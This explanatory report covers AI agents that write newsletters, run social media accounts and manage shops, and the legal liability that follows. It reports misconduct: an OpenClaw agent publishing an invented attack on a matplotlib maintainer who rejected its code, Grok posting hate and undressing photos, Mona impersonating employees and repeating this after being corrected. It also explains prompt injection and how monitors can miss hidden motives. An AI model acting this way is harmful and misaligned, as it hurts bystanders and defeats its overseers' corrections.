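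CJR's *Hyperlocal AI with a Million Subscribers* (2026) reports that PatchAM, an automated newsletter from the local news company Patch, has nearly a million subscribers in 14,000 communities. That is an average of about 70 per community, far too few to pay for an editor in each. Patch dropped its earlier, human-curated newsletters in 2023 because they weren't viable. Its chief executive, Warren St. John, says Patch tries to keep niche or divisive subjects such as local politics out of PatchAM, which probably also makes its mistakes less harmful. A publisher of this size could still have people read a random sample of items, or hold back any that accuse a named person of wrongdoing.

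### A newsletter for a retired model

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 and then gave it a newsletter called Claude's Corner. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that when the company interviewed the model about its retirement, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. The company describes this as an attempt to take a model's preferences seriously while the company remains uncertain whether models have moral status.

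Opus 3 was to write weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic's staff review each essay and post it by hand, but they don't edit the essays and have set a high bar for vetoing one, so a minor factual error could be published even if a reviewer noticed it. Anthropic also says that Opus 3 does not speak for the company.

Opus 3 can't publish anything itself, so it is more like a columnist than a publisher. Anthropic planned to try different inputs, including very short prompts, recent news and the model's own past essays. Past essays would let Opus 3 build on earlier ideas, but they could also lead to the kind of repetition that dominated Gemini's radio station. With only one essay a week, staff would have plenty of time to notice if Opus 3 began repeating itself.

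### Platformer's two attempts at automation

Platformer, a technology newsletter edited by Casey Newton, has tested agents on writing and editing. In *The reporter who tried to replace herself with a bot* (February 2026), Markianos described spending 20 hours building "Claudella", an agent based on Claude, to do part of her job. Claudella wrote items for a section that explains a news story and collects reactions to it. It took assignments in the staff chat, read the newsletter's database of links, and had a style guide and many examples.

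Claudella produced a draft in about two minutes. It ran out of paid model credit on its first assignment. Its second draft left out important information because the agent skipped every link that the staff had marked as used. The quality of the third draft surprised a colleague. In a blind test the next day, Newton identified the human version. Claudella had written seven earnest sentences of commentary, while Markianos had written three drier ones.

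Strict sourcing rules fixed the agent's early habit of inventing things, but it still sometimes linked to articles that did not support its claims, even when the claims were true. More instructions didn't always help. When Markianos asked it to be concise, it left out the roundup of reactions. It also favoured Anthropic when it wrote about AI companies.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same week, so Markianos gave the old and new models the same assignment and compared the results without knowing which model had written which. She preferred the new model's version but thought roughly half of it needed cutting. One assignment is weak evidence, though this was the closest either test came to a controlled comparison.

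About six months later, she built a second agent, on Claude Fable 5, to do Newton's job. Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* reports that she gave it nearly six years of posts, a record of every edit Newton had made to her articles, and almost a year of private staff chat. She asked it to write columns, edit drafts and join in the chat. It broke down partway through its first demonstration for Newton, but with help it wrote what she considered a pretty good column about a White House safety framework. Platformer posted the column as a separate document.

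The agent made about one factual error every two columns, which Markianos thought was not much worse than a human writer's rate. Someone would still have to check every column, because nobody knows in advance which ones contain errors.

The agent was much worse at editing. The journalist who built it found roughly 70% of its comments off the mark, compared with about 5% of Newton's. In one, it objected to her calling an angry social media post a "dunk". She still thought the useful 30% were worth having, because they arrived quickly and she could ignore the rest. A pipeline that applied every comment automatically might make a decent draft worse. On this evidence, an agent is a poor replacement for the person at the editing step, though these are one journalist's estimates of her own system.

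### Agents with their own blogs

On 17 November 2025 the AI Village, which gives several agents a shared goal, asked each of its agents to start a Substack blog, respond to other bloggers and build an audience. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) contains Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary of the results, with a warning that the summary may be inaccurate.

Seven agents had published by the first evening. Two Claude models wrote about consciousness, GPT-5.1 and another Claude model wrote about measurement and analytics, and Gemini 2.5 Pro documented faults in the platforms the agents used. Claude Haiku 4.5 then led a campaign to leave comments on other people's data blogs about a web counter that showed one visitor when there had been 121. According to the summary, the campaign had a "100% success rate" across 50 places, but that figure doesn't measure how many people then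 read the agents' blogs.

A few readers engaged seriously. A reader named Ashika pointed out that language models "wake up mid-conversation" with every output, and several agents replied with thoughts about continuity and identity. Another reader, Ophira, wrote a memorial poem for two agents that were leaving the project.

The agents spent much of the second week on a technical fault. OpenAI's o3 needed help with an automated script on GitHub, a site for storing code, and several agents left their blogs to assist. The script failed more than 17 times in a row because o3 had been editing a file in a duplicate folder, so its corrections never reached the real file.

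The agents then discovered that their histories of the same code didn't match. They also saw different numbers of comments on o3's farewell post. o3 counted nine, Haiku counted seven, and GPT-5.1 saw a total of ten but none of the comments themselves. According to the summary, the debugging took nine days, but the dates it gives for these problems all fall within five days.

The differences between what the agents saw may have an ordinary explanation. Git, the software GitHub is built around, keeps a separate copy of a project on each computer, and the copies differ until someone synchronises them. Comment counts can differ if agents load a page at different times. The agents nevertheless published posts about "Divergent Reality". The practical problem for a newsletter is that an agent can't answer a comment it doesn't see.

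### Subscribers, trust and errors

Deck's investigation of Good Daily drew an angry response. He told Blum, in *Reporter exposes network of AI-generated ‘local’ newsletters*, that people overwhelmingly felt they had been lied to. Undisclosed AI can't be the only cause of that reaction, because the testimonials were also misleading and none of the recipients he interviewed remembered signing up. Henderson suggested that relatives or hackers might have subscribed them, but offered no evidence. Some recipients were happy to keep the newsletter, including one in Fort Collins who wrote on Reddit that it was the only local news they got.

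CJR cites a Reuters Institute report that found readers can identify AI-generated news and like it less than human writing. Yet Ingram, who has covered technology for many years, writes that he wouldn't have recognised RuntimeWire's conference article as the work of agents. Neither observation shows how readers respond to being told that AI wrote an article. A publisher could measure this by sending the same edition to two groups of subscribers, labelling it as AI-written for only one group, and comparing how many in each keep reading.

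Subscriber numbers come mostly from the companies. 6AM City, a local newsletter company that bought Good Daily in 2025, says the network added more than 500,000 subscribers in under a year. If some of them never signed up, the figure overstates how many people wanted the newsletters. *How a local newsletter company is leveraging AI* (Owens, 2025) puts 6AM City's total at over two million subscribers in more than 400 markets. The company now starts AI newsletters in small towns for pennies a day, without hiring editors first.

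The evidence on accuracy is even weaker. Cochran's percentage is a founder's estimate, and Markianos's error rate comes from a small number of columns. St. John says that readers tell Patch several times a week that an item came from the wrong Springfield, but readers can report only the errors they notice. PatchAM is most useful in places with few or no other local news outlets, where readers are also least likely to notice that an item is false.

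## Posting and replying on social accounts

Agents that run social media accounts are more exposed than agents in any other role in these projects. They read whatever strangers send them, while an agent that writes a newsletter mostly reads sources that it or its operator picked. A customer needed access to a vending agent's Slack channel to talk it into a discount, but anyone with a free account can write to an agent on X. Because these agents usually answer in public, everyone can see a bad reply at once.

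Some companies run an account that replies to anyone who tags it, as xAI does with Grok on X. Some people have an agent post on their behalf alongside its other work. Other accounts present the agent as the author and make its owner less visible.

### From a mention to a public reply

The working cycle is short.

1. A mention or a timer wakes the agent. X users call Grok by typing "@grok" in a post, according to an xAI statement reposted on the page *groks instructies*. Many individuals use OpenClaw, free software that Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes as a set of prompt files, a connector to services such as email, and a timer.
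2. The harness gives the model its system prompt, the new post and often the conversation above it.
3. The model decides whether to answer. Grok is supposed to answer whoever calls it, while an agent on a timer can read the latest posts and go back to sleep.
4. The model writes a reply, sometimes after a web search.
5. The harness publishes the reply. A cautious operator would put an approval step here, but few do.
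6. Other people respond, and the model reads their responses the next time it wakes.

Strangers therefore write much of the model's input in step 2, and they can see the effect of their words within minutes and try again.

### Grok's replies in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's pay. xAI said someone had changed the account's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the account 24 hours a day.

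Less than eight weeks later, Grok posted antisemitic comments, invoked Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that an update to the code behind the account brought back a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The instructions stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the account at about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI says it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, so the account must have stayed on for at least about three hours afterwards.

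xAI tested the prompt with parts removed to find the cause, and blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) quotes. They were instructions to Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct"; to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging; and to understand the tone and context of a post and "Reflect that in your response."

The line about tone gave strangers control over how Grok behaved. If a thread already contained hate speech, matching its tone meant producing more, and xAI found that Grok prioritized agreeing with earlier posts over refusing. Each hateful reply then became part of the thread that Grok read next. The same kind of loop made the radio agents repeat their catchphrases, but here other people could start it deliberately.

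Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to another change, made over the 4 July weekend, when xAI updated Grok's public instructions to tell it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This line is not among the three xAI blamed, but it encourages similar behaviour to the first of them, and both changes may have contributed. Publishing the prompt, one of the remedies from May, probably helped little in July, because the old instructions came in through the code and outsiders reading the published prompt would not have seen them.

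xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. The next serious failure involved pictures. Around the turn of 2026, users asked Grok in public replies to undress people in photographs, including some children, and it often complied. X first restricted the account's image tools to paying subscribers, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Blocking a type of edit is a firmer remedy than rewording a prompt, provided the software recognises the requests.

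### An agent attacks a volunteer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The project requires that a human understand each contribution, and he and his colleagues had reserved this task to help new programmers learn. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him on its blog. According to Willison (2026), it also posted a link to the attack under the rejected code.

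Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. It claimed he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". It later apologised, but left the attack online and kept offering code to other projects.

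Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations that he had never written. It admitted that an AI tool had made them up and withdrew the article. The maintainers later decided that the code's speed gain was too fragile and that they would have rejected it anyway.

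### What the owner did and didn't do

The agent's owner came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the project a social experiment. The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to blog often so the owner could follow its work without getting messages. In the statement Shambaugh quotes, the owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its work, the owner usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the angry reaction to its blog post, the owner replied only, "you should act more professional".

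So the agent was already bringing matters to its owner, who could have stopped it, and the owner told it not to bring them. The owner's one precaution was to run the agent on an isolated virtual computer with its own accounts, which protected the owner's private data but did not protect Shambaugh.

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to let humans or AIs intimidate it. The file's "Only Real Rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information. The agent's attack broke at least the first half of that rule, which is more evidence that written rules only weakly constrain agents.

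Nobody knows who wrote every line of the agent's SOUL.md, as the standard version invites the agent to revise the file as it learns who it is. In a passage discussed on Hacker News, the owner could not say when "Don't stand down" was added, and assumed that some of the settings had drifted after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for agents. If so, the change was to the agent's standing instructions, which affect everything it does afterwards. The explanation would also suit an owner who did not want to be responsible for the line.

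Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the owner ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. His best evidence is that the agent researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could. He also found that it published the attack 8 hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. This makes a human author unlikely, but the owner could still have given a single instruction at the eighth hour, and has published no logs that would show whether this happened. The account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down.

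### Truth Terminal and its money

Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand artist and developer, put Truth Terminal on X in 2024. It was an early account presented as an AI agent's own, although Ayrey approved posts before publication. It posted jokes, obscenities and messages about an invented religion based on an old internet shock image. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that summer. In October, a stranger created a cryptocurrency token inspired by the religion. The account endorsed the token, and the token's total market value passed $1 billion in November.

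An account that attracts attention can move money even if the agent running it cannot spend any, because other people will trade on what it posts. Within two hours of Shambaugh's story spreading, someone created a token named after the agent Rathbun. Neither the agent nor its owner had issued it.

### How much of Moltbook was autonomous?

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where agents post and humans watch. An owner sends an agent a link, and the agent signs itself up. Agents there seemed to found a religion called Crustafarianism, write manifestos against humanity and invent a private language. Jack Clark's *Into the mist* compared the site to a "wright brothers demo" because it connected tens of thousands of agents, while earlier experiments had connected tens or hundreds. Clark works at Anthropic, whose models many of the agents used.

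Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents by the time Meta bought it. Meta confirmed the purchase on 10 March, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 different agents active in the site's first 61 days, about 6% of the claimed total.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents acting alone from those that people were prompting. OpenClaw agents normally wake every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while a person may prompt one at any moment. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of its intervals by their average. For example, an agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores above 1.

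Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six of the site's viral themes to the first accounts that posted about them, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The 15.3% is probably too low because agents can wake on schedule and decide not to post. An agent that posts at random on a quarter of its wakes will score about 0.87, which Li's method counts as ambiguous although no human is involved. Random skipping can't push the score above 1, so it doesn't explain the larger group. Bursts of interest in a topic might explain it, and so might owners switching off their computers at night.

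Li's main check relied on a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. This suggests those agents had attentive owners, but it doesn't suggest that the owners dictated their posts.

*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates that people steered only 15 to 20% of active posters. The study removed spam about creating crypto tokens, which made up 58% of the raw posts, then based its estimate on posting patterns and profile disclosures. The estimate may be too low because owners who pose as their agents are unlikely to disclose it. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* concludes that nobody can determine from the site's data whether a given agent is autonomous.

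Even an agent that posts on a schedule follows a personality file that a human usually started. The safest conclusion is that the manifestos and the religion are poor evidence of what agents do when left alone.

### The open database

Matt Schlicht, who created Moltbook, said he had left all of its coding to AI. In *Hacking Moltbook*, researchers at the security company Wiz report that they found a key in the site's public code within minutes of looking. The key opened the whole database because the site lacked the rules that should have restricted it.

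The database held 1.5 million access tokens, each of which let its holder post as one of the agents. It also held more than 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which included passwords for other companies' services. Only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. A person could register any number of agents with a simple program, or post as one without using an AI.

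Outsiders could also rewrite any post on the site, which Wiz proved by editing one after a first repair had closed off the private tables. Clark had called Moltbook a shared scratchpad for agents and wondered how they might use it to influence new arrivals. Until Wiz and the site finished the repairs, about three hours after Wiz's first message, anyone on the internet could have changed what thousands of agents would read by editing a popular post.

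### How a post can redirect an agent

Suppose a bakery's agent reads a reply that praises the bread and then tells AI systems to recommend a certain website. This attack is called prompt injection. The model receives the bakery's instructions and the stranger's reply as text in the same input. The harness can mark the reply as untrusted, and developers train models to ignore such commands, but neither measure works every time. Google's payment protocol is designed on the assumption that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection.

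An agent that can only post may publish the link. One with access to the owner's files may reveal a password, and one that can install software may give the attacker control of the computer. If the agent copies the stranger's sentence into its notes or personality file, the effect can last long after someone deletes the reply. Grok failed in July without any disguised commands, because its own instructions were to follow the mood of the thread.

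*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) measured how often agents on Moltbook might encounter harmful posts. 10a Labs, a security company, used a language model to sort 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days and classed 18.28% as harmful. Most of these were classed as "manipulative", a category that the company admits may be too broad. A more reliable figure is the 3,378 posts, or 1.48% of all posts, classed as malicious, which included attempts to collect passwords and to make agents install untrusted add-ons. A security specialist reviewed posts in this group by hand.

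An agent that read 50 random posts a day would have about a 53% chance of seeing at least one malicious post each day. This measures exposure, not how many agents obeyed. The malicious posts also appeared in ordinary discussions about trading and tools, so an owner could not avoid them by keeping the agent out of a few bad areas.

### Drafts, rate limits and empty wallets

Saving the agent's posts as drafts for a person to publish would have stopped the attack on Shambaugh, if the owner had read the drafts. As with newsletters, this is practical only at low volume. Nobody could read every Grok reply before it is posted, but xAI could hold back replies that include an edited photograph.

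Rate limits work against floods of posts and comments. 10a Labs recorded a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute on Moltbook, and Li found that four accounts produced 32% of all comments before the site intervened and 0.5% afterwards. But a rate limit would not have protected Shambaugh, because a single post was enough to hurt him.

Leaving out tools helps here too, because an agent can't be tricked into sending money or passwords it can't reach. An owner can also make the personality file read-only, which OpenClaw's standard setup does not do, so that nothing the agent reads can lead it to rewrite its own instructions. These restrictions don't stop an agent from posting something false or cruel, so a person or a program has to check the text.

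### What the platforms allow

In early 2026, X's automation rules let an automated account reply only to people who had invited contact, for example by mentioning it. Accounts that used AI to reply also needed X's written approval in advance. Bluesky's guidance for developers asks bots to respond only to users who have tagged them. These rules protect bystanders from spam, but an attacker can still send the agent hostile text by mentioning the account.

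LinkedIn is stricter. It bans automated accounts and removed HurumoAI's agents under that rule. GitHub's terms require a human to create every account. They allow a "machine account" if that person accepts the terms and takes responsibility for what it does, but the account's public profile doesn't have to name them. Rathbun's owner could therefore have followed the rules and still stayed hidden from Shambaugh.

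Moltbook tried to keep humans, rather than bots, from posting. It made agents solve a puzzle before each post, but 10a Labs found that a person could solve it by hand or with a language model, then publish through an agent's account.

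## Who supervises the agents and who answers for them

GitHub makes a human take responsibility for each machine account, but that person decides how closely to watch it. Operators supervise their agents mainly by approving actions in advance, reading logs afterwards, answering when the agent asks for help, or taking over the work themselves. Most operators combine several of these.

### What each kind of supervision costs and misses

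Approval takes the most time because the work grows with the number of actions. Luna, the San Francisco shop's agent, claims to make dozens of decisions a day. If 40 of them each needed a two-minute check, a supervisor would spend more than nine hours a week on one small shop, and the business would wait while that person slept. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a narrower approach, in which the company plans to keep requiring human approval for "high-stakes tool calls" until it is certain that its models and controls can withstand manipulation.

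An approver sees only what the agent proposes, so they miss anything it fails to do. When Mona missed the bakeries' deadlines at the Stockholm café, there was no order for anyone to reject. An approver can also miss a mistake spread over several reasonable-looking orders, unless they remember the earlier ones.

Reading logs afterwards doesn't delay the business, but there is far too much for people to read. In 2025 Andon Labs' staff could still follow almost every customer conversation at seven vending machines, but not all the agents' reasoning, tool calls and messages to one another. The company therefore used other models as monitors. Some checked short, overlapping stretches of the log for obvious misconduct in real time, and a reasoning model occasionally searched much longer stretches. This left people less to read, but the real-time monitors often had too little context to determine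 whether an agent's statement, such as "I have ordered your cube", was true.

Andon Labs also gave its agents a place for private notes, told them nobody else could see it, and monitored what they wrote. It had reasoning models summarise their thinking too, but acknowledged that a more capable model might detect the monitoring and hide its real motives. The company has described both methods in a public report, which may end up in future models' training data.

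Even a perfect log review finds a mistake only after the agent has made it, so the review helps only if the correction works. PYMNTS reports that Andon Labs told Mona to stop writing to the alcohol licensing office in an employee's name, and that Mona then wrote to the office again in a different employee's name.

Waiting for the agent to ask takes the least work of any kind of supervision, since people only have to answer questions. Luna takes "strategic uncertainties" as well as broken tools to its overseers, according to its post for Andon Market. But an agent won't ask about a problem it doesn't recognise. One worker wrote to Luna to say they would arrive at 10:45. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human* quotes Luna's reply that the hour from 10 to 11 was "always quiet", so the shop wasn't missing much. The worker, whom Andon Labs later dismissed, clocked in at 11:08.

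Human takeover requires someone with the time and authority to step in when an agent fails. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how two visitors from a hospital's digital psychiatry division, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy mugs at the shop in June while Luna was offline. The employee at the counter could have completed the sale in a minute, but nobody had authorised them to accept any form of payment. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with the shop, and the mugs arrived broken.

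Humans also tend to take over late. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said the company would step in over an illegal or unethical decision, and he didn't consider the dismissal to be either. Under that rule, Luna can make decisions that hurt the business as long as they are legal and ethical, which suits an experiment better than a shop that needs to survive.

Duet attributes the failures at the shop and café partly to poor governance, and proposes a written profile for each agent that sets out which actions it may take, in what contexts and on what conditions, and who oversees it. The operator could widen or narrow the agent's authority over time. A profile would help where an agent assumes it may do anything it is able to do. The Next Web mentions an agent in Australia that removed a person from a gym's waiting list because the software allowed it. But unless software enforces the profile,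 it is only another written rule that the agent could break.

### Is safety from human approval a mirage?

Andon Labs calls safety from human oversight "a mirage" in its Y Combinator entry, and this is partly a prediction. In the shop's launch post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company expects that humans "will not be able to stay in the loop" and that its guarantees to employees will become "intractable".

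The best argument for this view is scale. On the earlier assumptions, an owner of 100 shops would need about 133 hours of checking a day, or 17 full-time reviewers. People who approve nearly everything eventually stop reading closely, and a competitor that drops the checks saves the reviewers' wages. If businesses are going to remove the reviewers anyway, someone should find out what goes wrong while the damage is small. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Euronews (2026) that the company wants to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people, before this becomes normal.

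A shortage of reviewers isn't enough to show that their checks are worthless, and Andon Labs' own experience is evidence against the word "mirage", at least for now. Human approval stopped the $5 MacBook sales and the email to a university, and the company chose to keep it for important actions. Owners don't have to check everything. If only two of each shop's 40 daily decisions, such as a contract or a message to an official, needed human review, checking all 100 shops would take less than seven hours a day. This depends on software being able to pick out the right two, which is easy for a large payment and much harder for an email.

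### Publicity and the people who bear the errors

Barmann sees the shop as a stunt with no clear purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs, and admits that his own article adds to the publicity. According to Blooloop, Andon Labs says it is not doing this for "economic opportunity" and has no plans for a chain of AI-run shops. The attention helps its testing business, but critics know about many of Luna's and Mona's worst mistakes because Andon Labs published them.

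The objection that these experiments burden outsiders is harder to answer. *5th May 2026* (Willison, 2026) recalls that the AI Village infuriated the programmer Rob Pike by sending him unsolicited emails of gratitude as an "act of kindness". Willison considers Mona's demands on suppliers and the police far worse. The suppliers and police get only extra work from an experiment that brings Andon Labs knowledge and publicity. That would be true even if, as Andon Labs could argue, the demands took each person only a few minutes.

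Willison's remedy is to require human approval for outgoing actions that affect other people. In the most serious cases, this would have taken little time. A café writes to the licensing office only occasionally, so a person could have reviewed those emails in a few minutes and might have prevented the impersonation. Reviewing every message to a wholesaler would take much longer, but the harness could hold only those with "EMERGENCY" in the subject line.

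The shop's employees have more protection than the outsiders. Andon Labs guarantees their pay and promises them fair wages and full legal protections. Petersson told Fortune that the café had passed a Swedish labour inspection. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) quotes one of Luna's part-time employees, who called the work "the easiest job I've ever had" and his manager "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled him, and he worried more that the shop wasn't making money.

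These protections secure the employees' wages but don't prevent an agent's mistakes from disrupting their evenings. Sprudge, a coffee publication, considers staffing perhaps the most frightening use of Mona, citing the agent's messages outside working hours. The pay guarantee also depends on the employer being willing to lose money, and The Next Web doubts that an ordinary business would be. Andon Labs gave no protection to the applicants Luna interviewed without saying it was an AI.

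### How much help did Luna get?

SSRC's *Behind the Curtain*, which draws on a year of research inside a robotics laboratory, argues that people hide the human labour behind "autonomous" machines, and that this affects who gets the credit, who suffers harm and who avoids accountability. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News similarly accuses Andon Labs' developers of prodding the agent into "managing" the staff.

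The dismissal in August is the best-documented case, and humans were involved from the start. According to Mint, Luna wrote its employee handbook only after someone asked whether the shop had basic rules. The handbook said three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness to reduced hours or dismissal. When Andon Labs had Luna look up these rules, Luna proposed a verbal warning because it found no earlier formal step on file, but offered to recommend a harsher penalty if the company saw a reason. Andon Labs then said that formal conversations had already taken place, and Luna recommended dismissal. This information was relevant, but because it came straight after Luna's offer, Luna may have read it as a request for a harsher penalty.

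Andon Labs hasn't hidden its role in this case. Pirate Wires reports that the company wrote that Luna "needed a nudge", and The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes its caution that this was "a single event". Help that operators don't disclose is a bigger problem. Outsiders can't be sure which model recommended the dismissal, because Mint names Claude Opus 4.8 and The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6.

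Sceptics can also overstate how much humans direct the agents. The Next Web credits Luna with choosing the stock and hiring the staff, but writes in the same article that every decision of consequence has followed a human prompt. Andon Labs could settle much of this by publishing how often its people approve, prompt or overrule Luna each month, along with the shop's revenue.

### Contracts and misleading statements

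In its post for Andon Market, Luna claims responsibility for the shop's outcomes and writes that if the store fails, "it's my failure". But Luna has no property, so a supplier with an unpaid invoice couldn't collect anything from it. No US, Canadian or EU law treats an AI agent as a legal person, so someone harmed by an agent has to look for the person or company behind it.

The contracts an agent makes usually bind the company that runs it. Nearly every US state, including California, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated systems can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed it. Luna's candle orders therefore bind Andon Labs. A wholesaler can't see Luna's system prompt, so Andon Labs could hardly refuse to pay on the grounds that it had instructed Luna in the prompt to be careful.

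A customer who knows that an offer must be a mistake generally can't enforce it. The vending customer who ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 would probably have lost in court. Knowledge is harder to establish when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. The court asked what the programmer knew when writing the code. That test works poorly for a language model, which can make offers its programmers never imagined.

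A company can also be liable for what its system tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, which was against the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, and awarded the man about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

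A small-claims decision from one Canadian province doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning is easy to apply to other cases. A customer who had paid into the account that Claudius invented would have had a good claim against the operator of the vending business.

In later cases, courts have also allowed legal action against the company behind the software. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false claim by Grok's account on X about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screened applications for employers. The court reasoned that Workday could count as the employers' agent, and it refused to treat decisions by software differently from decisions by people. The ruling was preliminary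 and did not find that Workday had discriminated. Andon Labs developed Luna and employs the shop's staff, so it would have little chance of blaming a separate software supplier for a discriminatory decision.

### Unsafe food

Emrah Karakaya, an academic at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, warned that a food safety problem at Mona's café would raise questions about responsibility, according to UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns*. EU food law gives the main responsibility for food safety to the food business operator, the person or company in control of the business. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* reports that the café's website names Vectorview AB as its operator. If a customer had fallen ill from one of the sandwiches that Mona had staff make too far in advance, Vectorview AB would have had to answer for it.

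The customer might also try to claim against the software's developer. Under new EU liability rules, software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026 counts as a product, so its maker can be liable if a defect injures someone. The customer would still have to show that a software defect caused the illness, which could be difficult if the barista had noticed the old sandwich and served it anyway.

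### Dismissal, disclosure and commercial email

No California law yet deals specifically with dismissals by an AI manager, but SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, will when it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, described it as barring employers from relying solely on AI systems to fire or discipline workers. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* sets out further duties for an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system. A human must corroborate the result, for example by checking personnel records or interviewing witnesses. The employer must then tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output, and must say whom to contact.

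If the act had applied in August, Andon Labs' review of Luna's recommendation might have counted as corroboration, but the company would also have owed the worker a written notice. Andon Labs could have disputed that duty by arguing that it did not rely primarily on Luna, because its own staff had raised the matter and supplied the decisive fact. An employer that guides its AI manager could therefore have to tell its workers less than one that lets the AI work alone and then checks the result.

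The act does not cover hiring, so it would not affect Luna's short telephone interviews. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists a civil penalty of $500 per violation. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the act, but legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages.

From 1 January 2027, another California act bars workplace surveillance tools that infer a person's emotional state. Luna could still notice on camera that a worker was using a phone, but judging whether the worker looked bored would probably break the law.

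Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The amendments that took effect in July kept that start date but delayed the act's rules for high-risk systems, which include many used to recruit and manage staff, until December 2027 at the earliest. Mona emailed the licensing office in employees' names before the disclosure duty applied. If it sent the same emails now, its provider would probably be in breach.

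Since 2018, EU data protection law has limited decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone, and in many cases it lets that person ask for human review. If nobody at Andon Labs looked at Mona's choices, some of the roughly 30 people who applied to work at the café may have had that right.

US law is more permissive about email. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allows companies to send advertising to people who never asked for it, but the sender's details must be accurate and the subject line must not mislead. The sender must also identify each message as an advertisement, give a postal address and offer a way to opt out, and must honour opt-outs within ten business days. The rules also cover email to businesses, and penalties can exceed $50,000 per message. Authorities and internet providers can enforce the act, but recipients can't sue under it.

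Grok could therefore lawfully have sent the job seekers on Hacker News an advertisement for its CV service if it met these conditions, but not if it kept writing to people more than ten business days after they opted out. Qwen's invoices were riskier because the act is more lenient only towards messages about an agreed purchase, and the recipients had not agreed to buy anything. US consumer protection law also separately bans deceptive business practices. The gratitude emails to Rob Pike probably fall outside the act because they advertised nothing.

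All these rules depend on identifying the operator. The Next Web expects harder liability cases when an agent has no operator. For now, someone usually pays for the model and the computer, but that person may be anonymous. Even if Scott Shambaugh, the software volunteer, had a strong legal claim over the invented details in the agent's attack on him, he might not have known whom to sue.
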